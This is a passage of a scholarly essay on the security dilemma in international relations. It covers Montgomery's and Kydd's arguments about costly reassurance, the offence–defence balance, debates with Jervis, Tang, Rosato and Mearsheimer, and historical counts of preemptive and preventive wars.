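A state usually has to give up some of its strength to show that it is peaceful, and it will badly need that strength if its rival turns out to be greedy. Defensive realists such as Glaser think that restraint often makes a state safer and that a state can reveal its motives by changing its military posture. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that this account is incomplete because the changes needed to reveal motives will often leave a peaceful state open to attack. In his account, only one rather unusual combination of military conditions avoids this.

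### Swords, shields and the balance between them

The first of the two variables in Montgomery's argument is whether governments can tell offensive forces from defensive ones. The coastal guns and landing ships in the earlier island example are easy to tell apart. A tank division is harder to classify, because an army needs tanks both to invade and to drive out an invader.

The other variable is the offence–defence balance, which *When Does Competition Become Conflict?* (Blagden, 2021) defines as the relative ease of attack and defence. Some theorists express it as the ratio of what an attacker must spend to what a defender spends. If attackers need three times the defender's strength, a country facing 60 divisions is safe with more than 20. If they need only two thirds of the defender's strength, the country needs more than 90 divisions, its neighbour then needs more than 135, and the arms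 race has no natural end. Theorists have generally held that mobility favours the attacker and firepower the defender. Critics object that nobody can measure the ratio, and some prefer to count casualties.

Jervis described four possible worlds, based on whether attacking or defending is easier and whether offensive and defensive forces look different. The most dangerous is the one in which forces look alike and attacking is easier. The safest is the one in which forces look different and defending is easier, since states can then protect themselves with weapons that threaten nobody. Montgomery argues that this safest world makes reassuring a rival no easier, although defensive realists usually thought it would be the best one for doing so.

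### Which gestures are both safe and convincing?

Suppose a state moves a tenth of its military budget from offensive to defensive forces. This changes how well it can protect itself and lowers its chance of conquering another state. Say the lost chance is worth nothing to a security seeker, 0.2 to a mildly greedy state and 0.8 to a very greedy one, in the same units as the earlier payoffs.

If outsiders cannot tell offensive forces from defensive ones, they cannot see whether a state has switched to defensive forces. A greedy state could claim to have switched and keep its offensive forces. Both greedy states and security seekers can make this claim without giving anything up, so it is not evidence of their motives. The only visible way left to signal motives is to cut forces as a whole, which also reduces the state's protection.

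The table shows what each type gains or loses, using invented numbers and ignoring any money saved.

| Conditions and gesture | Security seeker | Mildly greedy | Very greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces look alike: cut a tenth | −0.5 | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| Forces differ, offence has the advantage: switch a tenth | −0.5 | −0.7 | −1.3 |
| Forces differ, neither has the advantage: switch a tenth | 0 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
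| Forces differ, defence has the advantage: switch a tenth | +0.5 | +0.3 | −0.3 |

With the payoffs used earlier, a gesture works only if a greedy state loses at least 1.5 times as much from it as a security seeker does. In the top two rows, the mildly greedy state loses only 1.4 times as much, so no cut or switch of any size can distinguish it from a security seeker. The very greedy state loses 2.6 times as much, so a gesture can expose it, but only if the security seeker accepts a real loss of protection.

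When neither side has the advantage, a security seeker loses nothing by switching, but a greedy state still loses its chance of conquest. At even odds, being trusted is worth 1.5 to a greedy state. Switching about a fifth of the budget would therefore deter a very greedy state from doing the same, and switching three quarters would deter a mildly greedy one. Montgomery finds that states can reveal their motives safely in this combination of conditions.

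Montgomery argues that when defence has the advantage, defensive forces reveal little about a state's motives, because even a mildly greedy state gains by switching to them.

Kydd's argument does not need an exactly neutral balance, which must be rare. A security seeker can accept some danger if the expected reward is large enough. Suppose offence has a smaller advantage, so that switching a tenth of the budget reduces a security seeker's protection by 0.2 instead of 0.5. A mildly greedy state then loses 0.4 for each tenth, twice as much as a security seeker. Switching three eighths of the budget would deter the greedy state, and the security seeker would lose 0.75, less than the 1 it can accept losing at even odds. Kydd asks only that a gesture be worth the danger, while Montgomery wants one that carries no danger. This difference may matter little in practice for a state as exposed as Metternich's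 Austria, because any loss of protection harms it so much.

A small defensive advantage can weaken the signal more. If switching a tenth of the budget gave every state 0.1 more protection, a mildly greedy state would lose only 1 by switching its whole budget, and it would accept that loss to be trusted.

The two sides also have to agree on the balance between offence and defence. A government may think it is making a sacrifice by scrapping its landing ships, while a neighbour that believes defence is stronger sees only a gain in efficiency. Offensive realists add, in Blagden's summary, that states can turn defensive forces to offensive use. A greedy state that could do this quickly would give up its chance of conquest only briefly, so switching to defensive forces would be weaker evidence of peaceful motives.

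### Why strong defences call for large concessions

Once every state has defensive forces, a state can still make a gesture by cutting its own. Montgomery argues that when defence has the advantage, only large concessions reveal benign motives. The earlier three-to-one ratio shows one way this could happen.

Suppose two neighbours have 60 divisions each, and either would reduce its army to 10 if it trusted the other. A greedy state would need 30 divisions to conquer a neighbour that had only 10, so it could cut its army in half and still conquer a neighbour that trusted it. Only a cut to below 30 would be convincing. But a state that cut to 20 or fewer could be conquered by a neighbour that still had 60. To reveal its motives safely, a security seeker must therefore cut its army by more than half but less than two thirds.

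If the state also needs 10 divisions to guard another border, it cannot safely go below 30 in total, so no cut is both safe and convincing. Yoder's worry about dangerous third states therefore applies to arms cuts as well as to pacifist commitments.

But strong defences also make mistrust less dangerous. In this example, each neighbour can protect itself with a third of the other's strength. A state facing an army of 60 needs a little over 20, and its neighbour then needs only about 7, so both could reduce their forces step by step without learning anything about each other's motives. A mildly greedy state with only defensive forces also can't do much harm. Montgomery's result is therefore a bigger problem for Kydd's claim that security seekers will recognise each other than for the claim that they will not fight. A fight is still most likely when offence has the advantage and forces look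 alike.

### Three attempts at restraint

Montgomery illustrates the argument with the Anglo-German naval race and the arms cuts of two Soviet leaders.

In the Anglo-German naval race, a country could show its aims only by building fewer battleships, not by choosing a different kind, because any battleship could escort merchant ships or blockade a port. Britain's Liberal government trimmed its building programme before the Hague peace conference of 1907, but Germany sped up its own in 1908, and in 1909 Britain authorised eight more battleships. Deeper British cuts would have been dangerous because the navy had duties beyond countering Germany. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Lessons from the Anglo-German Arms Race for the United States Navy* describes British squadrons stationed on five continents.

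**Khrushchev's troop cuts.** Nikita Khrushchev announced several large reductions in the Soviet armed forces between 1955 and 1960, the last of them by 1.2 million men. He also boasted about missiles in this period. The CIA (1960) noted his claim to have "outstripped" the United States in developing intercontinental missiles, although he was careful not to present them as decisive by themselves. A government that relies on missiles needs fewer soldiers whether it is greedy or peaceful, so even a very large troop cut may do little to weaken it or to show that its motives are peaceful.

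In a 1987 treaty, Gorbachev agreed that the Soviet Union would destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States did. The next year he announced a troop cut that included withdrawing tank divisions from East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, where they could most easily have attacked Western Europe. These were large concessions, of the kind Montgomery thinks a state must make to reveal its motives when defence is strong. They did not leave the Soviet Union open to conquest, because it kept thousands of nuclear weapons, a reserve that few states have.

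Leaders may be able to put their own political positions at risk, as well as money and security. *Getting Your Message Across* (Bowen 2021) examines nine Soviet attempts to reassure the United States and argues that how much the Soviet state gave up or put at risk cannot explain which ones American officials believed. They believed a gesture when the Soviet leaders had taken a political risk themselves, for example by acting against the interests of the army. Bowen judges that American officials misread the troop cut of 1956 but correctly assessed those of 1960 and 1988.

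If Bowen is right, leaders can sometimes reassure a rival by risking their own careers instead of their country's security. The gesture still has to be harder for a greedy leader to make than for a peaceful one. That is plausible if a greedy leader needs the generals' support for a later war, but even a peaceful leader would hesitate to offend the army if he depended on it to stay in office.

### Can the other side take some of the risk?

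Shiping Tang, a scholar of international politics, challenged Montgomery's article, and the two debated uncertainty and reassurance in the journal that had published it (Tang and Montgomery 2007, *Correspondence*). Montgomery's article deals with military reassurance, so its conditions do not apply to the domestic evidence in Kydd's argument. A free press, for example, can raise trust without weakening a state's borders.

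Arms control can also be risky, even though both sides disarm together. Yoder, citing work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, points out that inspectors have to see much of a state's forces to check that it is keeping an agreement, and what they see may reveal where it is vulnerable. A peaceful state that means to comply can therefore have a sound reason to refuse inspection, so refusal is weaker evidence of greed than it looks.

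Yoder also describes how the danger of revealing peaceful motives helps greedy states hide theirs. If a strong gesture is too risky, a security seeker will make only a weak one. A greedy state can imitate a weak gesture while giving up little, so the peaceful state's caution makes the two look alike.

The state that wants to learn the other's motives can sometimes ease this problem by changing its own policy. Yoder describes two ways a declining power might do this with a rising one. It could contain the rising state to a limited degree regardless of how that state behaves, which leaves a greedy state with less to gain by pretending to be peaceful. Or it could withdraw from a region and watch what the rising state does there with its greater freedom to act.

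In both cases the observer takes a risk to get the information. Limited containment is unpleasant for a peaceful rising state and may worry it, while withdrawal could give a greedy one territory or influence. A sensible government would test its rival's motives in a region it could lose without serious harm. Not every state can do this, but where one can, the security seeker being tested does not always have to take the whole risk itself.

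### The claim that no evidence is enough

Montgomery thinks reassurance is possible under narrow conditions. Rosato and Mearsheimer are more pessimistic. Rosato's book *Intentions in Great Power Politics* argues that great powers can rarely, if ever, be confident that others have benign intentions, because the information they would need is extraordinarily hard to get. The book applies this argument even to famous cases of supposed trust, such as Germany and Russia in Bismarck's time and the rapprochement between Britain and the United States from 1895 to 1906.

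Rosato doubts that a state's weapons can reveal its motives. He argues that great powers seldom cut their forces deeply because deep cuts make them vulnerable and can also suggest a lack of resolve. Appearing irresolute, a danger familiar from Jervis's deterrence model, is a problem for a peaceful state even if it could spare the weapons.

In the 2026 article, Rosato uses this pessimism to argue against offence–defence theory, which holds that under some conditions great powers can escape the security dilemma or cooperate in spite of it. He compares the logic of the two theories and examines the record from 1871 to 1990 to argue that competition is nearly constant, but he allows that its intensity varies. This variation matters because a theory that predicts competition everywhere can be right about nearly every pair of great powers without explaining why some of them only bought a few more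 ships while others went to war.

Historians also cannot easily show from the record that competition was rational. If two governments competed because they misread good evidence, their case would support Rosato's prediction but would not contradict Kydd, who expects biased states to compete. To test Kydd's claim, a historian would have to show that each side wanted only security and had drawn the best conclusion it could from what it knew.

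Mearsheimer (2011) takes a different approach in *Realists as Idealists*, a review of Glaser's book *Rational Theory of International Politics*, which sets out how a rational state should act. He says briefly that states cannot signal their intentions meaningfully, but then accepts Glaser's theory for the sake of argument. He points out that, on Glaser's own account, great powers have often behaved recklessly. The first state to follow Glaser's advice would therefore be surrounded by states that do not.

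Such a state has reason to fear recklessness as well as greed. A reckless state may start a war it is likely to lose, so ordinary deterrence may not stop it. Allies may arrive late or behave foolishly, and even a winning coalition has to fight a destructive war. Mearsheimer concludes that a rational state in this position should seek a large advantage in power and seriously consider preventive war against a rising state. He concedes that this may frighten reckless states and make them more aggressive.

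This argument leaves Kydd's thesis about fully rational pairs mostly intact. Mearsheimer himself says there is little doubt that the world would be much more peaceful if all or nearly all states followed Glaser's theory. But two rational security seekers might each suspect the other of being reckless, and Kydd's signals do little to reassure them, because a reckless security seeker would also make a peaceful gesture. Suppose a gesture proves that a neighbour is a security seeker, but one security seeker in five is reckless enough to attack anyway. The observer can then be only 80 per cent sure of peace. That is enough for a state that needs to be two-thirds sure, but not for one that needs to be 95 per cent sure.

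### What should a rational state do with its doubts?

Glaser and Kydd accept that doubt remains, but argue that a fully rational state weighs the worst case by its probability instead of assuming it will happen. Glaser made a related point against offensive realism in 2011. According to Blagden, Glaser argued that states differ in how inclined they are to attack, that this must affect the likelihood of war, and that offensive realists simply assume these differences don't exist.

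Suppose a state is unsure whether its neighbour will stay peaceful. If the state stays unarmed, it gets a payoff of 100 if the neighbour is peaceful and 0 if the neighbour attacks. If it arms and keeps watch, it gets 95 in peace, because weapons cost money, and 50 if it has to fight, because it is prepared. If it attacks now, it is certain to win, but its losses in the war reduce the payoff to 60.

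At 95 per cent confidence in the neighbour, staying unarmed is worth 95 on average, arming 92.75 and attacking 60. At 60 per cent, arming is best, with an average of 77. Attacking is best only when confidence is below about 22 per cent.

A state that looked only at the worst case would attack, because its worst result is 0 if it stays unarmed, 50 if it arms and 60 if it attacks. It would attack even if it were 99 per cent sure that its neighbour was harmless. Rosato's great powers instead compete with varying intensity, which is much closer to how a state in this example behaves if it weighs probabilities and has only moderate confidence in its neighbour. Rosato's conclusion therefore doesn't need the worst-case rule, and would be more convincing without it.

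The result depends heavily on how good the state's defences are. In the next table, only the payoff from fighting a later war with prepared forces varies.

| Value of a later war | Attack now | Arm and watch | Stay unarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (strong defences) | Never | Below 94% confidence | Above 94% |
| 50 | Below 22% | 22% to 91% | Above 91% |
| 10 (weak defences) | Below 59% | 59% to 67% | Above 67% |

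When defences are strong, a state has no reason to attack, however much it doubts its neighbour, but it will arm unless it is nearly certain that the neighbour is peaceful. When defences are weak, arming makes sense over a narrower range of confidence in the neighbour, because weapons that hardly help are not worth buying. The state then has to choose between trusting its neighbour and attacking it, and a modest change in confidence can change its choice.

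Blagden reaches a similar conclusion about real states. He agrees with the pessimists that the offence–defence balance does not let states read each other's intentions reliably. But he argues that the balance affects whether competition turns into war, because a state with a reason to attack will do so only if it also thinks it can succeed without unacceptable losses. Mearsheimer says the offence–defence balance is not a useful concept, but in Blagden's reading offensive realists rely on a version of it, for example when they claim that large bodies of water make conquest difficult.

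The critics therefore make a much better case for competition than for war. If Rosato is right that trust among great powers never gets very high, even fully rational security seekers will usually keep armies they would rather not pay for. War requires more than low trust, and *Intentions in Great Power Politics* claims only that mistrustful states "may even go to war". Mearsheimer (2025) goes further, arguing in *War and International Politics* that war is the dominant feature of international life. But he attributes this mainly to politics being fundamentally conflictual, rather than to two contented states failing to recognise each other as such.

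Competition can still lead to war if it destroys the trust that was keeping the peace. In the earlier example of Kydd's spiral, two security seekers with unfavourable intelligence reports each began with 27 per cent trust, which fell to about 7 per cent after both had armed. If each treated its level of trust as its confidence in peace, both would switch from arming to attacking in the middle row of the table. With strong defences, they would go on arming and watching each other.

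## Does the rational account remove the tragedy?

The security dilemma became famous for cases in which two contented neighbours arm, lose trust in each other and finally attack. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Glaser credits Jervis with explaining how states with "fundamentally compatible goals" still end up in competition and at war. Kydd expects this to be rare among states that reason well. One could object that if nearly every war needs somebody greedy or biased, the security dilemma no longer explains how decent, sensible people come to destroy each other, and we didn't need a new theory to explain wars caused by greed or bias.

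The complaint is better treated as an argument than as any one scholar's position. Schweller made a similar complaint, but against structural realists, and Kydd built on it. Most of the material for the complaint comes from Jervis and Tang, though Jervis was writing about the Cold War and Tang about ethnic conflict. Tang's view of the danger of war is also close to Kydd's.

### What makes a conflict tragic?

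Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, calls international politics tragic when states want mutual security, or would at least settle for it, but their own behaviour makes it harder to achieve. The strife then comes from how the two sides interact rather than from an existing clash of goals.

According to Jervis, the records of two such governments should show each regretting the strife and looking for ways to reduce it, while worrying that the other might take reasonableness for weakness. Neither would seize a chance to expand unless it thought its safety depended on expanding, but each would expect the other to seize one. Each would see even a friendly gesture from the other as an attempt to make it lower its guard.

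Jervis calls this a "no fault" explanation. The leaders may have been wrong, but their evidence was ambiguous and trusting a hostile rival would have been very dangerous, so they were not ill-motivated or even unreasonable. Jervis notes that the explanation is also politically attractive, because it would have given the two countries a good basis for reconciliation if the Cold War had wound down as Gorbachev hoped instead of ending with the Soviet collapse. This political appeal is a reason to check the explanation carefully before accepting it in any particular case.

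Security seekers can fight each other because of error or because of doubt. In a conflict of error, at least one government misread good evidence that the other side was afraid. Butterfield's wars are mostly like this, at least as Booth and Wheeler explain them, because each government fails to see that its own army is frightening. In a conflict of doubt, both governments drew the best conclusion they could from what they knew, and the conclusion was false. Better understanding would have prevented either conflict, but only in a conflict of error could the governments have gained it from the evidence they had.

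The complaint against Kydd treats decency and good sense as the same thing. A biased government can still be decent, so Kydd's thesis allows for as many conflicts of error as Butterfield's account might require, though it doesn't blame them on anarchy. Only a conflict of doubt, in which both governments were decent and sensible, would support the complaint.

Kydd's formal models contain those as well. In the earlier spiral example, false reports left two security seekers with about 27 per cent trust in each other, far below the two-thirds threshold, so each was right to arm. If they later opened their archives to each other, neither would find that it had made a mistake.

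The rational account does not remove the tragedy, but it does make its purest form uncommon. Jervis (1999) argues in *Realism, Neoliberalism, and Cooperation* that realists and neoliberals (who generally expect more from international institutions) disagree less about how much conflict there is than about whether it is unnecessary, given that states seek security. By the same reasoning, Kydd could expect as much conflict as Mearsheimer does and still think that most of it could have been avoided.

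### Could the governments have known?

How common conflicts of doubt are depends on how well governments can judge each other's motives, and Jervis is much less hopeful about this than Kydd. The same hostile act can come from hope of gain or from fear of loss. Jervis reasons that if conduct alone revealed the motive, states would presumably recognise a security dilemma when in one and try to cope with it. He therefore recommends archival research, but warns that even this may not settle the matter, since historians still cannot agree whether the First World War arose from a security dilemma. A foreign minister in 1914 had far less evidence than those historians have.

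This is a serious point, but a government can act on less certainty than a historian wants. It can also experiment, which a historian studying Kaiser Wilhelm cannot do. *The security dilemma and ethnic conflict* (Tang, 2010) lists two ways to read another state's present intentions: watching how it treats other states, and signalling one's own good intentions to see how it reacts.

States' failure to recognise a security dilemma also does not prove that the evidence is poor. They may handle good evidence badly, as Jervis documented for much of his career.

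### Two governments, two stories

Another reason Jervis doubted that governments could understand each other is that he thought actors "often live in very different perceptual worlds". Better evidence alone would not remove this problem, which he saw as partly responsible for the security dilemma. In *Psychology and Security*, he compared international politics to *Rashomon*, the Japanese story and film in which several people take part in the same events and perceive them very differently. He preferred this to comparisons with chess, or with poker, which people sometimes choose because international politics involves so much deception.

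The comparison shows that the formal models assume states agree on what game they are playing, which the participants in *Rashomon* do not. A chess player sees every piece, while a poker player cannot see the other hands but knows the rules and what cards are in the pack. Kydd's states are like poker players: neither knows the other's type, but both know how common greedy states are, how each type behaves and how often intelligence reports are wrong. Acemoglu and Wolitzky let states misread each other's actions, but their states still know how often that happens.

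Suppose a government pulls a brigade back from the border as a gesture of peace. It is 60 per cent confident that its neighbour is a security seeker, and it thinks that a security seeker would respond in kind 90 per cent of the time and a greedy state 30 per cent. The neighbour takes the withdrawal for a routine rotation and does nothing. By Bayes' rule, the first government's confidence should fall to about 18 per cent. Both sides have reasoned correctly from what they believed was happening, yet the gesture has left them worse off than if the brigade had stayed.

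A wiser government would allow for the possibility that its neighbour might not notice the gesture. If it had seen an even chance of that, its trust would have fallen only to about 49 per cent, and it could have tried a more obvious gesture. Booth and Wheeler, in the H-Diplo/ISSF tribute to Jervis, use the term "security dilemma sensibility" for a related skill, the ability to see how fear may influence other people's conduct and how one's own actions may contribute to that fear.

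Don Casler and Keren Yarhi-Milo, who studied under Jervis, discuss his view in the roundtable that Gavin introduces in *The Stunning Impact of Bob Jervis*. They write that people who look at the same situation often reach different conclusions about it, which confounds standard theories of rational choice. As they present Jervis's view, this Rashomon effect is a core dynamic of world politics that leaders mostly cannot escape, rather than a random departure from rationality.

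Having a different picture from one's rival and failing to realise it bear on Kydd in opposite ways. Two governments can rationally form different pictures because they have different histories, sources and worries. A fully rational actor, as defined here, can therefore be mistaken about how its rival behaves. The models leave this out, so they probably understate how often conflicts of doubt occur. Jervis says that decision makers are slow to realise that a rival has a different picture, which is a bias.

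Jervis traces some of it to self-regard. American officials believe that North Korea broke the nuclear agreements of 1994 and 2005. He thinks there is much truth in this, but that they don't appreciate how far the United States also went back on its word, especially over the 1994 agreement. Leaders find it painful to admit that they have harmed others or looked untrustworthy, so each side blames the breakdown on the other's bad faith. He suggests that leaders might do better if they were more cynical about themselves.

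### When understanding does not help

The conflicts discussed so far arise because two states do not understand each other. Jervis also describes conflicts that would remain even if they understood each other completely. One source is the worry that a neighbour now known to be peaceful cannot guarantee that it will stay peaceful. By the earlier calculations, though, this worry explains moderate arming better than it explains war.

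Booth and Wheeler recount that Jervis's earlier writings treated security competition under anarchy as inescapable, but in 2002 he announced a rethink. War among the United States, the European Union, Japan, Australia, Canada and New Zealand was no longer a serious prospect, and he called this community "a proof by existence" that uncoerced peace is possible without a central authority. Offensive realists strongly disagreed. No government in the community can bind its successors, so if Jervis was right, states can live safely without a guarantee about the future, provided they have good enough reason to expect restraint.

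The harder case is what Jervis calls a deep security dilemma. Both sides would give up the chance to expand in exchange for security, but no available arrangement would make them both secure. He says the obstacles may include fear that the other side's relative power is growing dangerously, technology, events that neither side controls, and the sides' own ideas of what security requires. Unlike a security dilemma based on mistrust, a deep one contains no missed opportunities, or moments when a better policy would have transformed relations.

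His simplest example is a pair of states that each feel safe only with the larger army. They may sincerely agree to forgo any advantage, but each still has an incentive to break the agreement. Suppose a state's payoff is 4 if it has the larger army, 2 if both armies are small, 1 if both are large and 0 if it has the smaller one. Building a large army is then better whatever the other side does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither side would change its choice if it learned that the other was only afraid.

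Japan in the 1930s is a possible historical example. It expanded partly to secure supplies for a war with the West that its leaders thought likely. Jervis doubts that understanding and good statesmanship could have prevented the conflict, or even just the war, as calling it an ordinary security dilemma would imply. Even in retrospect, he finds it hard to see how anyone could have made Japan secure or changed its leaders' expectation of war, which grew out of Western domination of China and the West's refusal to treat Japan as an equal.

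The divided Germany of the Cold War shows how events outside the rivals' control can create the same problem. Jervis argues that a united, neutral Germany would have been worse for both superpowers than the division for which scholars have often blamed one or the other. This is because both would have courted it, and it would undoubtedly have wanted nuclear weapons and the freedom to lean either way, alarming whichever superpower it leaned away from. Division gave each superpower a stake in keeping things as they were. In this case the two sides found an arrangement both could accept, though it harmed the Germans.

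A deep security dilemma also undermines the usual advice to conciliate frightened states. If nobody can reassure such a state, conciliating it may be as fruitless and dangerous as appeasing an aggressor, and Jervis says that its defensive motives then do not matter. He cites Henry Kissinger's view that revolutionary regimes are disruptive less because they are inherently aggressive than because they are too insecure for anyone to reassure.

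Booth and Wheeler question whether a deep dilemma, in which two states cannot both be safe, is still a security dilemma. They have good reason to, because such states have a real conflict of interest, whatever their motives. The irony that Jervis placed at the centre of tragedy is also weaker here, because the two states could not have had the peace that their own efforts ruin in an ordinary spiral.

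The answer also depends a good deal on why the states cannot feel safe. One of Catherine the Great's ministers held that whatever "stops growing begins to rot", and a government that believes this must compete even if it wants only security. But the belief is a poor general rule, and a fully rational government would test it against the many states that stopped growing and survived. The superpowers pursued nuclear superiority largely because they feared inferiority, long after each could destroy the other regardless of who was ahead. Jervis writes that mutual security became possible only when both were willing to give up the hope of superiority in return for arrangements that denied it to the other side. When states feel unsafe because they are mistaken about what safety requires, Kydd can call the mistake bias.

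Sometimes the requirement is accurate, as in the earlier example in which attackers needed only two thirds of a defender's strength. Commitment problems can have the same effect when a rising state cannot bind itself to restraint. In such cases, fully rational states with defensive motives can fight even though each understands the other perfectly. Kydd's thesis then holds only if we don't call these states security seekers.

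### Who counts as a security seeker?

The definitions used so far allow that move. In Jervis's description, Japan was neither greedy nor a security seeker. It might have stopped if it had felt safe, but it did not prefer the status quo to conquest. This gap between the two definitions is hard to see in a formal model, because payoffs record what an actor gains from each outcome but not why. The state that needs the larger army ranks its outcomes in the same order as the greedy actor in the first payoff table.

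A 2009 article by Tang offers a way to sort such cases. It defines a genuine security dilemma by three essential conditions: anarchy, some accumulation of power, and no malign intentions on either side. Misperception can make the dilemma worse but does not create it. Anarchy is a necessary condition, not a direct cause, and it need not be international. When a country's central authority collapses, the groups inside it may find themselves in the same position. Some of the measures a state takes to protect itself do make it safer.

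The third condition depends on a distinction between motives and intentions. Tang defines motives as preferences over goals, such as security or territory, and intentions as preferences over strategies for reaching those goals. Tang writes that all states want power, but a malign state seeks it by deliberately threatening others and a benign state does not. Knowing that a state wants security therefore does not show that its intentions are benign.

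| What the state does | Motive | Intentions, for Tang |
|---|---|---|
| Arms out of fear, but is content with its borders | Security | Benign |
| Seizes a neighbour's land because it sees no other way to be safe | Security | Malign |
| Would seize the land even if it were safe | Greed | Malign |

Tang's usage differs from the older vocabulary in the middle row. Tang rejects the idea that "defensive" or "security-driven" expansion is benign, and argues that accepting it means giving up the basic difference between benign and malign states. If at least one of the two states is malign, Tang does not call the result a security dilemma, even if fear plays a large part in it. For example, relations between the superpowers went through a classic spiral from about 1944 to 1948, but Tang considers Stalin's Soviet Union malign and so denies that this was a security dilemma.

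Tang's test has a practical advantage, because motives can be very hard to pin down. Jervis shows that they look different depending on which link in the chain of ends and means one examines. Khrushchev's missiles in Cuba seem defensive if he wanted to protect Cuba and the Soviet Union. They seem offensive if, as later research suggests, he wanted them to press the United States over West Berlin. They seem defensive again if he pressed over Berlin to keep West Germany free of nuclear weapons and to prop up East Germany. Tang's test does not require anyone to trace the chain to its end, because deliberately threatening the American position in Berlin would count as malign whatever its purpose.

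Tang holds that a genuine security dilemma generally does not lead to war, but this supports Kydd less than it seems to, because it depends on Tang's definition of a malign state. Wars usually begin when one side attacks, and if attacking for safety's sake makes a state malign, few wars could have two benign participants. Suppose historians identified 20 wars in which nobody was greedy, and 15 of them began when a frightened state seized land it thought it needed. All 20 would count as wars between states that wanted only to be safe if we judged the states by their motives, but only five would if we judged them by their intentions, even though the facts about the wars are the same.

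Tang's scheme can also hide how a state became malign. Tang treats Franjo Tudjman, who led Croatia as Yugoslavia broke up, as an aggressor. Tang allows that the words and conduct of the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic may have made Tudjman one, but says that he was still an aggressor. That judgement may be right for his victims, but anyone asking about tragedy needs to know how he changed. Tang describes this kind of change in general terms as a move from defensive to offensive strategies in pursuit of the same goal. A relationship could start as a genuine security dilemma, frighten one side into an attack, and so stop being one shortly before the war. A historian who studied only the final month would find an aggressor and might miss, in the ten years before it, the kind of predicament that Butterfield described.

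Jervis also blurs the line between security seekers and aggressors. He writes that few states are completely satisfied and that almost all will try to improve their position now and then if the costs and risks are minimal. On a strict definition, hardly any state would be a security seeker. So he reserves "aggressive" for states that will make strenuous and dangerous efforts to expand, and he describes the two sides in a security dilemma as preferring the status quo to the costs and risks of expansion. This is a weaker condition than preferring the status quo to expansion itself, and a state that meets only the weaker condition stays peaceful only while those costs and risks are high enough to deter it. Peace between two such states would depend as much on their defences as on their knowledge of each other.

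Kydd's thesis therefore holds best for states in the top row of the table. The more fearful, expansionist states we count as security seekers, the more often security seekers will fight and the less Kydd's signals will help, because such a state may judge its neighbour correctly and still want its land.

### Is a rare tragedy a smaller one?

If conflicts of doubt make up only a small share of all conflicts, the complaint against Kydd is partly right. The security dilemma then explains few wars by itself, and anyone who took it for the usual cause of war has lost that explanation. But Kydd is not alone in reaching this result. Jervis's 2001 article finds elements of a security dilemma in the Cold War but traces its root to a clash of social systems. Gavin had just read the article when he first met Jervis, and he asked him, "If the Cold War is not a security dilemma, then what is?" He also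 asked whether Jervis believed that the security dilemma existed at all, and Jervis replied with questions of his own. Tang, who does believe in it, excludes the Cold War's opening years and expects little war from the cases that remain.

The rarity of arms races between two security seekers makes them worse for the states involved. In the earlier example with fairly reliable intelligence reports, two security seekers made up only about 3 per cent of the pairs in which both sides built weapons. An impartial outsider who saw both sides building would be 97 per cent sure that at least one of them was greedy. Each government, with only about 7 per cent trust left in the other, would be nearly as sure that the other was greedy.

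Conflicts of doubt could cause much of the harm even if they are a small share of cases. One such conflict between two nuclear powers could kill more people than all the wars that greedy states started in the same century.

Governments could also misuse Kydd's conclusion. Jervis observes that when people who urge a belligerent policy are warned that it could lead to war, they often reply that war will come only if the other side wants it. Sometimes they are right, as they would have been about Hitler, but he thinks we should be suspicious of an argument that so many have used as a justification. A leader who had read Kydd could make the same argument sound more respectable. Serious conflict usually requires someone greedy or biased, the leader knows that his own government is not greedy, and few governments think themselves biased, so he would conclude that the fault lies abroad. In a conflict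 of doubt, both leaders could reason this way, judging their own governments correctly but wrongly blaming each other.

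## What do history and experiments with people show?

Historians who read both governments' papers can sometimes see that two leaders wrongly blamed each other, a mistake the leaders themselves could not see. Kydd's thesis would be in doubt if historians had found many such pairs, and scholars have searched past wars for them. Experimenters have instead assigned motives to players, so they don't have to guess them, but the players are students rather than governments.

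### How many wars fit?

Frightened states seem especially likely to start preemptive wars, in which a state attacks mainly because it expects the other side to attack very soon. The political scientist Dan Reiter's *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) examines the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980 and finds only three that were preemptive: the First World War, China's entry into the Korean War in 1950, and Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967.

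The number of wars between two security seekers is probably smaller still, because a state that fights out of fear may face an opponent that wants more than security. By June 1967 Egypt had moved troops into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping, and its government did not recognise Israel. Jervis attributes Mao Zedong's decision to fight in Korea to his belief that American troops north of the 38th parallel would menace China. But those troops were trying to unite Korea by force, so the United States was not simply defending the status quo.

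China's entry into the Korean War is also one of ten cases that Jeffrey Taliaferro, a defensive realist, listed of states expanding for security. Tang objects that it is the only one that fits. This objection depends partly on how Tang defines a malign state. Someone who judges states by their motives instead could count some of the other nine, and those cases would be hard for Kydd to explain.

Lindley (2006) gives a much higher count in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*. The paper covers 79 wars from 1816 to 1997 and includes preventive wars, in which a state attacks now to avoid a worse position later. His best estimate is that 29 per cent were preemptive or preventive, with a range of 19 to 33 per cent depending on the coding rule. He uses databases that label states as "revisionist" or "status quo", and infers that a status quo state felt compelled to attack if its target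 was revisionist. The status quo states that started such wars had less than half the power of the states they attacked, while revisionist attackers had at least twice their victims' power. This suggests that the status quo attackers acted out of desperation.

However, this rule covers only wars in which the target was a revisionist state. At least 19 per cent of the wars, or about 15, fit it, and Kydd would expect conflict in all of them. The revisionist label could be wrong in some cases, since a frightened state that demands a buffer zone also wants to change the status quo.

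*Historical Trends on Preemption* argues that scholars such as Reiter understate how often states strike first. It also discusses why the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly after 1945 to attack the Soviet Union, and suggests that the most important reason was probably a strong moral aversion to starting wars.

Kydd's claim is about how often security seekers fight when they face each other, but a list of wars leaves out cases like this, which ended without war. Lindley's databases contain about 2,300 disputes in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. If a third of these were between two security seekers, fewer than one in 200 of that third would have led to a preemptive war, even if all three of Reiter's wars were between security seekers. The one-third figure is an assumption, because nobody has established both sides' motives in all 2,300 disputes.

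Other scholars have tried to classify wars directly by motive. *The Past and Future of War* identifies the pursuit of standing, or rank among states, as the main cause of war, with security and wealth secondary. A state that would fight for rank even if it were safe is greedy in the sense used here, so this result favours Kydd. But this method requires choosing one main motive for leaders who usually had several, and leaders who wanted glory also had good reason to write about danger in their official papers.

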